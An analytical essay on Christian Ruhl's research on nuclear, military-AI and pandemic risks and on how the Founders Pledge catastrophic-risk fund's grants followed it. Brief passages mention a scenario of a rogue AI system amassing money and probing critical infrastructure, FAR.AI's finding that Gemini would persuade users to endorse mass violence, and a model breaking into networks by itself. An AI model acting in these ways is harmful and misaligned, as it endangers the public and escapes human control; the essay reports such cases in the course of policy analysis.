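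The leading example was the International Autonomous Incidents Agreement. The idea came from the US National Security Commission on AI, which modeled it on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the American and Soviet navies. With money from the GCR Fund, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tried to turn it into usable rules. At a workshop Ruhl attended, experts played out a 2030 crisis in the South China Sea under different rules. His notes, Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, describe a basic gap in a 2014 memorandum on encounters between American and Chinese forces, whose definition of "military vessel" seems to exclude ships without crews.

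Thomas Shugart wrote the resulting study, CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024). Autonomy is mostly software, so an observer cannot tell an autonomous drone from a remotely piloted one. Shugart therefore favours rules about things the other side can check, such as a drone's position, lights and radio broadcasts. He also proposes a signal for a machine that is no longer under its operator's control, possible exclusion zones for armed drones, and a promise to keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed craft.

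Such agreements have done some good. After 1972, collisions between the American and Soviet navies became fewer and less severe, though Soviet warships still shoved American ones in the 1980s. India and China had agreements limiting their forces along their border, and when their soldiers clashed in 2020, they fought with fists and clubs. People died, but guns might have killed many more. Shugart warns that either side may ignore the rules in a full-blown crisis, and that a violation could then become a justification for escalating.

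Shugart thinks the United States could benefit from adopting the rules alone. Breaking Defense reported that participants in a wargame run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution agreed, even if China refused to sign or broke its word. Ruhl's caution about nuclear wargames applies to this wargame too. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Michael Horowitz still described the agreement as something governments could create.

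### An AI hotline and an "AI Manhattan Project"

In the Lawfare article, Ruhl extended the idea to civilian AI. A 1971 agreement had committed Washington and Moscow to tell each other about nuclear accidents and some missile launches. He proposed a similar agreement for AI, with a new hotline or an explicit promise to use the existing lines. It might also require notice of major training runs. In one of his scenarios, Beijing and Washington might have only minutes to respond after China learns that an advanced system from a laboratory in a third country is gathering money on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure.

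An answer within minutes is a lot to expect from a line that has gone unanswered for much longer. Whoever picked up would also need to understand the problem. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a later proposal, lists speed, resilience, expertise and agreed protocols among the gaps in the existing lines. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings with a narrow agenda, because the two countries have sustained such meetings before. These seem a more realistic start, although a scheduled meeting would not help in Ruhl's scenario.

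Ruhl also feared that governments would take over the race. In November 2024 a report to the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities. Ruhl warned of "the specter of an AI Manhattan Project" on Founders Pledge's impact page. If leaders believe such a system would bring a decisive military advantage, a rival has reason to spy on the project, sabotage it or even attack before it succeeds. The project's managers also have reason to skimp on safety.

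Supporters of a national project can answer that losing the race to China would be worse. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from Ruhl's former employer, Perry World House, experts also debate whether the danger is greatest during the race itself or in the ambiguous period before anyone has the technology.

Tom Barnes wrote Founders Pledge's general report on advanced AI, so it is not a statement of Ruhl's views. Its summary on the Founders Pledge side puts more weight on companies, which it describes as racing without enough caution while governments lack the resources to restrain them. It recommends funding resilience, government capacity, coordination between major players and technical safety research. One commenter objected that developers would suffer in an AI catastrophe too, so ignorance of the consequences may be a bigger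 problem than bad incentives. Ruhl's concern with rival states overlaps mainly with the recommendation on coordination.

### Pandemics

Ruhl's Founders Pledge guide to catastrophic biological risks describes the same pattern he had found in nuclear funding. Funders disproportionately neglect the worst pandemics, even though these would do disproportionate damage. The guide therefore advises donors to hedge against cases in which the usual defences have failed. For his research in 2023, Ruhl interviewed Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, and Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Both said that COVID-19 had left policymakers tired of the subject. Money was also disappearing because the philanthropies associated with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed with it.

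Pandemic risk comes partly from great-power rivalry and partly from cheaper genetic engineering, which increases the number of people who could release a dangerous pathogen. Ruhl favoured defences that work whatever the pathogen is. They are useful against an unknown disease, and they let researchers prepare without publishing details that could help an attacker. Vaccines are less dependable in the worst case because they take months to develop and make, and may not be possible at all.

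Germicidal ultraviolet light is one such defence. It damages the genetic material of microbes, so lamps in a building can disinfect the air before anyone identifies the disease. Ruhl was investigating it with his colleague Rosie Bettle in 2023, and he discussed it the following June on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. About five minutes of the episode covered ultraviolet light, and 22 covered hotlines. His published work has roughly the same balance, but in the *AMA* session he said he would not argue for putting nuclear security ahead of biosecurity or emerging technologies for funding.

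### Are there too many steps to measure?

One participant in that session, who did similar work, raised the problem that nearly all of this work depends on four steps succeeding in turn. Research has to attract attention or money, the money has to pay for advocacy, the advocacy has to persuade policymakers, and the policy has to reduce the risk. If each step has an even chance of working, all four succeed about 6 per cent of the time. The participant added that funders mostly justify such projects by what they already believe about the projects' impact.

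Ruhl agreed that this was difficult. He said the most promising approach was to compare projects with each other, using ever more rigorous impact multipliers, and that ambitious work in global health faces the same problem. Comparing projects helps a donor who has already decided to spend on catastrophic risks, but it doesn't establish whether even the best project is a better use of money than bednets. The comparison with global health is only partly right, because people campaigning for a health policy can eventually check whether fewer people are dying, while work on catastrophic risks, as Ruhl himself said, gets little feedback.

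Some of his proposals are much easier to evaluate than others. Researchers can test whether ultraviolet lamps reduce infections in an ordinary flu season, before any engineered pandemic. They can count collisions at sea before and after two navies agree on rules. A hotline is much harder to judge, as Ruhl acknowledged in the Lawfare article, because governments keep most crisis calls secret and nobody can observe what would have happened without the hotline.

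## How far did the fund's grants follow Ruhl's research, and what changed after Ruhl left?

In May 2025, a month before Ruhl changed employers, the GCR Fund made its largest grant of the year, $400,000 for research on how to end a nuclear war. Founders Pledge's *Impact Summary* (2026) lists it among the organisation's milestones for 2025. The grant supports Jeffrey Lewis at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies and Kori Schake at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Founders Pledge says its staff developed the proposal with Lewis from Ruhl's research on what to do after a nuclear strike.

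Few of the fund's grants can be traced clearly to Ruhl's research. The link is documented when Founders Pledge has said that a grant came from his research. It is likely when the fund paid for something Ruhl had specifically recommended, although someone else may have had the same idea. Other grants are only consistent with his views, which are broad enough to fit many projects.

The one-year CNS–AEI project covers communication between governments during a nuclear war, ways to reach a negotiated peace, and "dead hand" systems, which could launch a retaliatory strike after a country's leaders are dead. It also covers how AI agents might affect negotiations. Founders Pledge describes this work in its reports on 2025 but names no war plan or policy that has changed because of it.

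### The Carnegie project

A much larger grant also has a documented link to the research. Hannah Yang, who handles communications for Founders Pledge's research team, writes that the findings of the team's nuclear report were the model for "Averting Armageddon", a three-year project at the Carnegie Endowment on keeping a limited nuclear war from growing. Outside donors gave the project $2.504 million in January 2024 on the advice of the fund's managers. That is more than the fund spent from its own money on all projects before 2025.

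Ruhl and Carnegie probably influenced each other. James Acton leads the project, and Ruhl had relied on him to explain why foundations avoid the subject. The grant may therefore reflect what Carnegie already wanted to study as well as what Ruhl concluded.

Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) addresses the same problem but should not be credited to the grant. According to its acknowledgements, the money came from the Effective Ventures charities and Longview arranged it. The study still helps to show whether Ruhl's fund had the right focus. In three workshops in 2024, 36 experts estimated how likely a crisis between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China was to escalate from each level of violence to the next. In about two-thirds of cases, their estimates implied that a nuclear war was more likely to stop after an adversary's first use of a nuclear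 weapon in its own region than to reach a nuclear attack on an American state.

The researchers also calculated how much the chance of such an attack would fall if the probability of each step fell by 1 per cent. The late steps mattered most, especially the step from American nuclear use to a strike on the United States. But many participants struggled to name a practical way to make those steps less likely. This supports Ruhl's claim that the subject needs research, though it gives a donor little reason to expect quick results. The numbers are also uncertain, since the estimates of all-out war in one scenario involving China differed by twenty orders of magnitude.

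### Talks between rivals

The Pacific Forum's talks between American and Chinese nuclear experts lost their US government funding in 2019 and had not been held in person since, according to Founders Pledge's *Global catastrophic risks*. In September 2023 the fund's managers advised on a $200,000 grant that let the talks resume. Reuters described the 2024 talks as the first informal ones on nuclear weapons in five years, in a story cited in the fund's mid-year report (Founders Pledge, 2025). The grant was probably linked to Ruhl's research, because his work on hotlines had already led Founders Pledge to recommend such dialogues to donors.

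The resumed meetings are a real result, since the group had gone years without any. It is much harder to find out what the experts then told their governments and whether anyone acted on it. The fund supported the Pacific Forum again in 2025, giving $250,000 towards a new dialogue that includes Russia, exactly the amount Ruhl had estimated a year of talks would cost.

The fund's managers also came to think that the existing dialogues were badly coordinated. Founders Pledge's *The National Academies’ Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks* explains that organisers kept inviting the same leading Chinese AI experts to discuss similar questions, while nobody covered other topics. In 2024 Founders Pledge gave $429,000 to set up the Conclave, a forum at the National Academy of Sciences. Twice a year it brings together the organisers of the dialogues, officials who might use them and the foundations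 that fund them. They compare what they have heard without breaking the confidentiality of each dialogue.

Founders Pledge designed the Conclave with the Academy after policymakers complained that they could not see what all these dialogues were doing. The project is probably linked to Ruhl's work on Track II dialogues, since he had asked how ideas from them would reach policymakers. At the cost Ruhl gave for a dialogue, the same money would have funded another one for about 20 months, so the Conclave is worth funding only if it makes the existing dialogues noticeably better. Founders Pledge says other funders have since contributed, which is encouraging, though fewer duplicate invitations to the same Chinese experts would be a stronger sign.

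In December 2024 the fund's managers began work with Carnegie on a separate project about competition over AI. The fund and a group of donors together gave $300,000 for talks with China, advice to policymakers and work with AI companies on making large public-private projects safer. The grant closely matches Ruhl's warning about an AI Manhattan Project, so a link is likely too.

### Military AI, pandemics and new organisations

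Ruhl probably also influenced the CNAS project on an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement. He had publicly recommended such an agreement before the fund paid for a year of work on it, which comes close to documenting his influence. Governments have not signed such an agreement.

The protective-equipment grants fit Ruhl's preference for defences that work against any pathogen. Giving What We Can lists a grant to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security for a campaign to get pandemic-proof equipment into the US Strategic National Stockpile, and another to Blueprint Biosecurity for a 2024 workshop on such equipment in Southeast Asia. Ruhl had interviewed Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins centre for his research, so the centre's grant is probably linked to that work. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks* counts advocacy for stockpiling among the fund's achievements, but the advocacy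 would protect people only if the government bought the equipment.

Acton, Lewis and Inglesby all informed Ruhl's work, and their institutions all received grants. This is a natural way to find good projects in small fields, but it also means that some of the people who helped Ruhl identify gaps later received money to fill them. That is a particular concern because the fund discourages unsolicited applications.

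The largest advised grant was consistent with Ruhl's views on biosecurity, but the idea came from outside the fund. In October 2023, donors gave $3 million to launch the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which works to prevent the misuse of biotechnology. Yang writes that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, brought the idea to Founders Pledge. IBBIS has since released the Common Mechanism, free software that helps companies check synthetic DNA orders so that they do not sell someone the parts of a dangerous pathogen.

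Global Shield, an advocacy organisation that presses governments to prepare for catastrophes of every kind, has a similarly loose connection to Ruhl's research. Six Founders Pledge members and the fund gave it $550,000 when it was short of money. It has the most concrete policy result of any of these projects. According to Founders Pledge, it worked with Congress to require a new review of the plans for keeping the US government running in an emergency.

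Founders Pledge also mentions that Global Shield held a summit on catastrophic risks in September 2024 and that RAND later published an assessment of them. RAND staff attended the summit, but the order of events does not show that it influenced the assessment. Open Philanthropy's later grant to Global Shield is better evidence of the organisation's quality. The funder's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists the grant as $2.32 million, more than four times the launch money.

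### The 2025 portfolio

The fund's ten grants in 2025 show its priorities most fully. Ruhl was still a lead for at least part of that year. The amounts below come from Founders Pledge and are rounded where necessary.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Dialogue | AI |
|---|---:|---|:---:|:---:|
| CNS and AEI | $400,000 | Research on ending a nuclear war | | |
| Pacific Forum | $250,000 | US–China–Russia nuclear talks | Yes | |
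| CNAS | $250,000 | Talks on AI with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Yes | Yes |
| INHR | $200,000 | US–China talks on AI and biosecurity | Yes | Yes |
| Institute for Progress | $150,000 | Government expertise on AI and biosecurity | | Yes |
| Institute for Security and Technology | $140,000 | Planning for US–China talks on advanced AI | Yes | Yes |
| Tarbell Center | $100,000 | Journalism about AI | | Yes |
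| Arms Control Negotiation Academy | $100,000 | Teaching arms control experts about AI | | Yes |
| Brookings and Hoover | $50,000 | Briefings for officials on US–China AI talks | Yes | Yes |
| Inter Mediate | $40,000 | Back channels between nuclear rivals | Yes | |

Of the $1.68 million total, about 24 per cent went to the right-of-boom project, 55 per cent to dialogues and 59 per cent to work on AI. These shares add up to more than 100 per cent because four of the six dialogues were about AI. The 59 per cent excludes the small AI component of the CNS–AEI project.

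This is largely the portfolio one would expect from Ruhl's writing. His best case for the whole field was that right-of-boom work would make up a quarter of nuclear funding, and it made up nearly a quarter of his own fund's total grant money. The share for dialogues includes a grant to CNAS for talks among the United States and its partners, which matter because they make many of the chips and machines that advanced AI needs. Without that grant, dialogues between rivals received about 40 per cent, some of which paid for planning and briefings rather than the meetings themselves.

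By contrast, the fund supported work on pandemics only where it overlapped with AI. It made no grants in 2025 for protective equipment or ultraviolet light, although Ruhl had argued for such defences.

The fund's $40,000 to Inter Mediate was its share of a joint grant through the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers. Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation separate from the Carnegie Endowment, puts the full award at $400,000. The grant covers channels between the United States and China, India and Pakistan, India and China, and the United States and North Korea. The Consortium also gave the Atlantic Council $385,000 for wargames on how limited nuclear strikes affect the course of a war. The wargames are close to Ruhl's subject, but the grant for them does not appear among the fund's own grants.

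### What the fund received and spent

In 2023 the fund received $534,688 and granted $322,170. Outside donors gave $5.51 million on its managers' advice, about 17 times as much as the fund itself granted. In 2025 the fund received $8.25 million and granted $1.68 million. From its launch to the end of 2025, it received $10.93 million and granted $3.57 million.

Founders Pledge's figures for 2024 don't match its all-time totals. Its account of that year gives $5.1 million contributed, $2.1 million granted and 12 projects funded, without making clear whether these are yearly or cumulative. Subtracting the 2025 figures from the all-time totals leaves only $2.67 million contributed and $1.90 million granted for all the years before 2025. If the $5.1 million were right, the fund would have received at least $13.3 million by the end of 2025, about $2.4 million more than Founders Pledge now reports.

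The later figures are more believable because contributions minus grants come close to the balance that Founders Pledge gives for December 2025. The earlier figures may include money that members gave alongside the fund, as they did for Global Shield, but no source confirms this. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks* lists $10.8 million contributed in 2025, but that figure is for the wider programme, including the Patient Philanthropy Fund and gifts made directly to recommended charities.

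The fund's balance in December 2025 was $7.46 million, about two-thirds of everything donors had ever given. Much of the money had arrived late in the year. Ruhl had helped build the fund, but other people would make most of its largest spending decisions.

Donors have little outside help in judging those decisions. Giving What We Can once recommended the fund because Founders Pledge, an impact-focused evaluator, managed it. It now recommends only programmes backed by evaluators that its own researchers have examined and chosen to rely on, and it no longer recommends the fund. Giving What We Can does not evaluate individual charities, so this change is not a judgment of the fund's grants, and people can still donate to the fund through its site. Nearly all the published evidence about the fund's results comes from Founders Pledge, which has an interest in attracting donations.

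### New leaders and a turn towards AI regulation

Libbie Prescott began leading the programme in January 2026. She trained as a molecular biologist and had worked as an American diplomat and as a programme director at the National Academies, the Conclave's host. When Founders Pledge introduced her, it promised to continue its work on great-power competition, AI safety, biosecurity and nuclear risk, including research on ending wars. By July, Matt Lerner was leading the programme. The reason for the change is unclear.

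The programme kept its central idea through both changes. Founders Pledge still calls cooperation between great powers "a precondition for successfully navigating transformative technology", and applies this to its work on AI and biosecurity as well as nuclear weapons. That is a stronger claim than Ruhl made at the launch, when he did not suggest that every risk depended on geopolitics. Founders Pledge estimates that foundations give only $1 million to $4 million a year to unofficial diplomacy involving the United States. If that is right, the fund's $930,000 for dialogues in 2025 was between about a quarter and nearly all of what foundations give in a typical year.

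After Ruhl left, the fund's grants changed more than its thesis did. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants totaling about $1.16 million, including $200,000 from its donor community. The largest, $500,000, went to FAR.AI, a research group that tests whether AI models will manipulate people. Apart Research received $200,000 for similar work. Both were preparing tests for the European Union's AI Office, which was due to gain the power in August to enforce rules on general-purpose AI. The fund itself contributed $400,000 to FAR.AI's project and $100,000 to Apart Research's, and Founders Pledge dates both contributions to June.

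FAR.AI had already shown that such tests can change a company's behaviour. It found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, though the model refused a direct request to endorse it. After FAR.AI told Google, the company cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. This is a reason to fund FAR.AI, but it happened before the grant, so the grant did not cause it.

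Future Matters, a nonprofit in Berlin, received about $300,000 to coordinate around 130 organisations working on AI policy and biosecurity. The fund's page dates this grant to July, although Founders Pledge counts it in the first half of the year. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, received $100,000 for polling and press work to defend Britain's AI safety institutions. The last $63,000 went to the EvalEval Coalition for a public dashboard that makes the results of AI tests easier to compare.

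The five grants fit Tom Barnes's report on advanced AI, which emphasizes government capacity and coordination, much better than they fit Ruhl's work. None of them pays for talks between rival powers. The Future Matters grant does resemble the Conclave, because both pay for coordination that no group would provide alone.

Ruhl's departure may not be the main reason for the shift. AI already accounted for 59 per cent of the 2025 grants. Sammy Martin, the Founders Pledge researcher who explained the new grants, cited the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to break into computer networks by itself and the deadlines regulators had to meet. A fund under Ruhl might have responded to the same developments, though probably with more money for talks with China.

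In October 2026 the fund returned to international security with three grants totalling $250,000, according to Founders Pledge. The largest, $100,000, continues the Asilomar Dialogues on AI and nuclear weapons with the United Nations' disarmament research institute and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, which Founders Pledge had helped to launch with $1.86 million in 2022. Another $80,000 funds a study of how a conflict in space could turn nuclear, through discussions with Chinese experts and an exercise on the United States and Russia. The remaining $70,000 funds a feasibility study of an independent centre that would pool data on objects in orbit, so that governments would be less likely to mistake an accident for an attack on their nuclear command systems. Ruhl wanted hotlines for much the same reason, but the centre could be useful even if China did not answer hotline calls.

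Known direct grants for 2026 total about $1.2 million, and roughly four-fifths of that went to the five AI projects. The true share could be different, because the fund's page showed only the June and July grants in September and only the October grants in November, and it may have listed others in between. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* is also incomplete, partly because some grants are confidential. The known grants are only about a sixth of the money the fund held at the end of 2025, so one large grant to either field could change the split.
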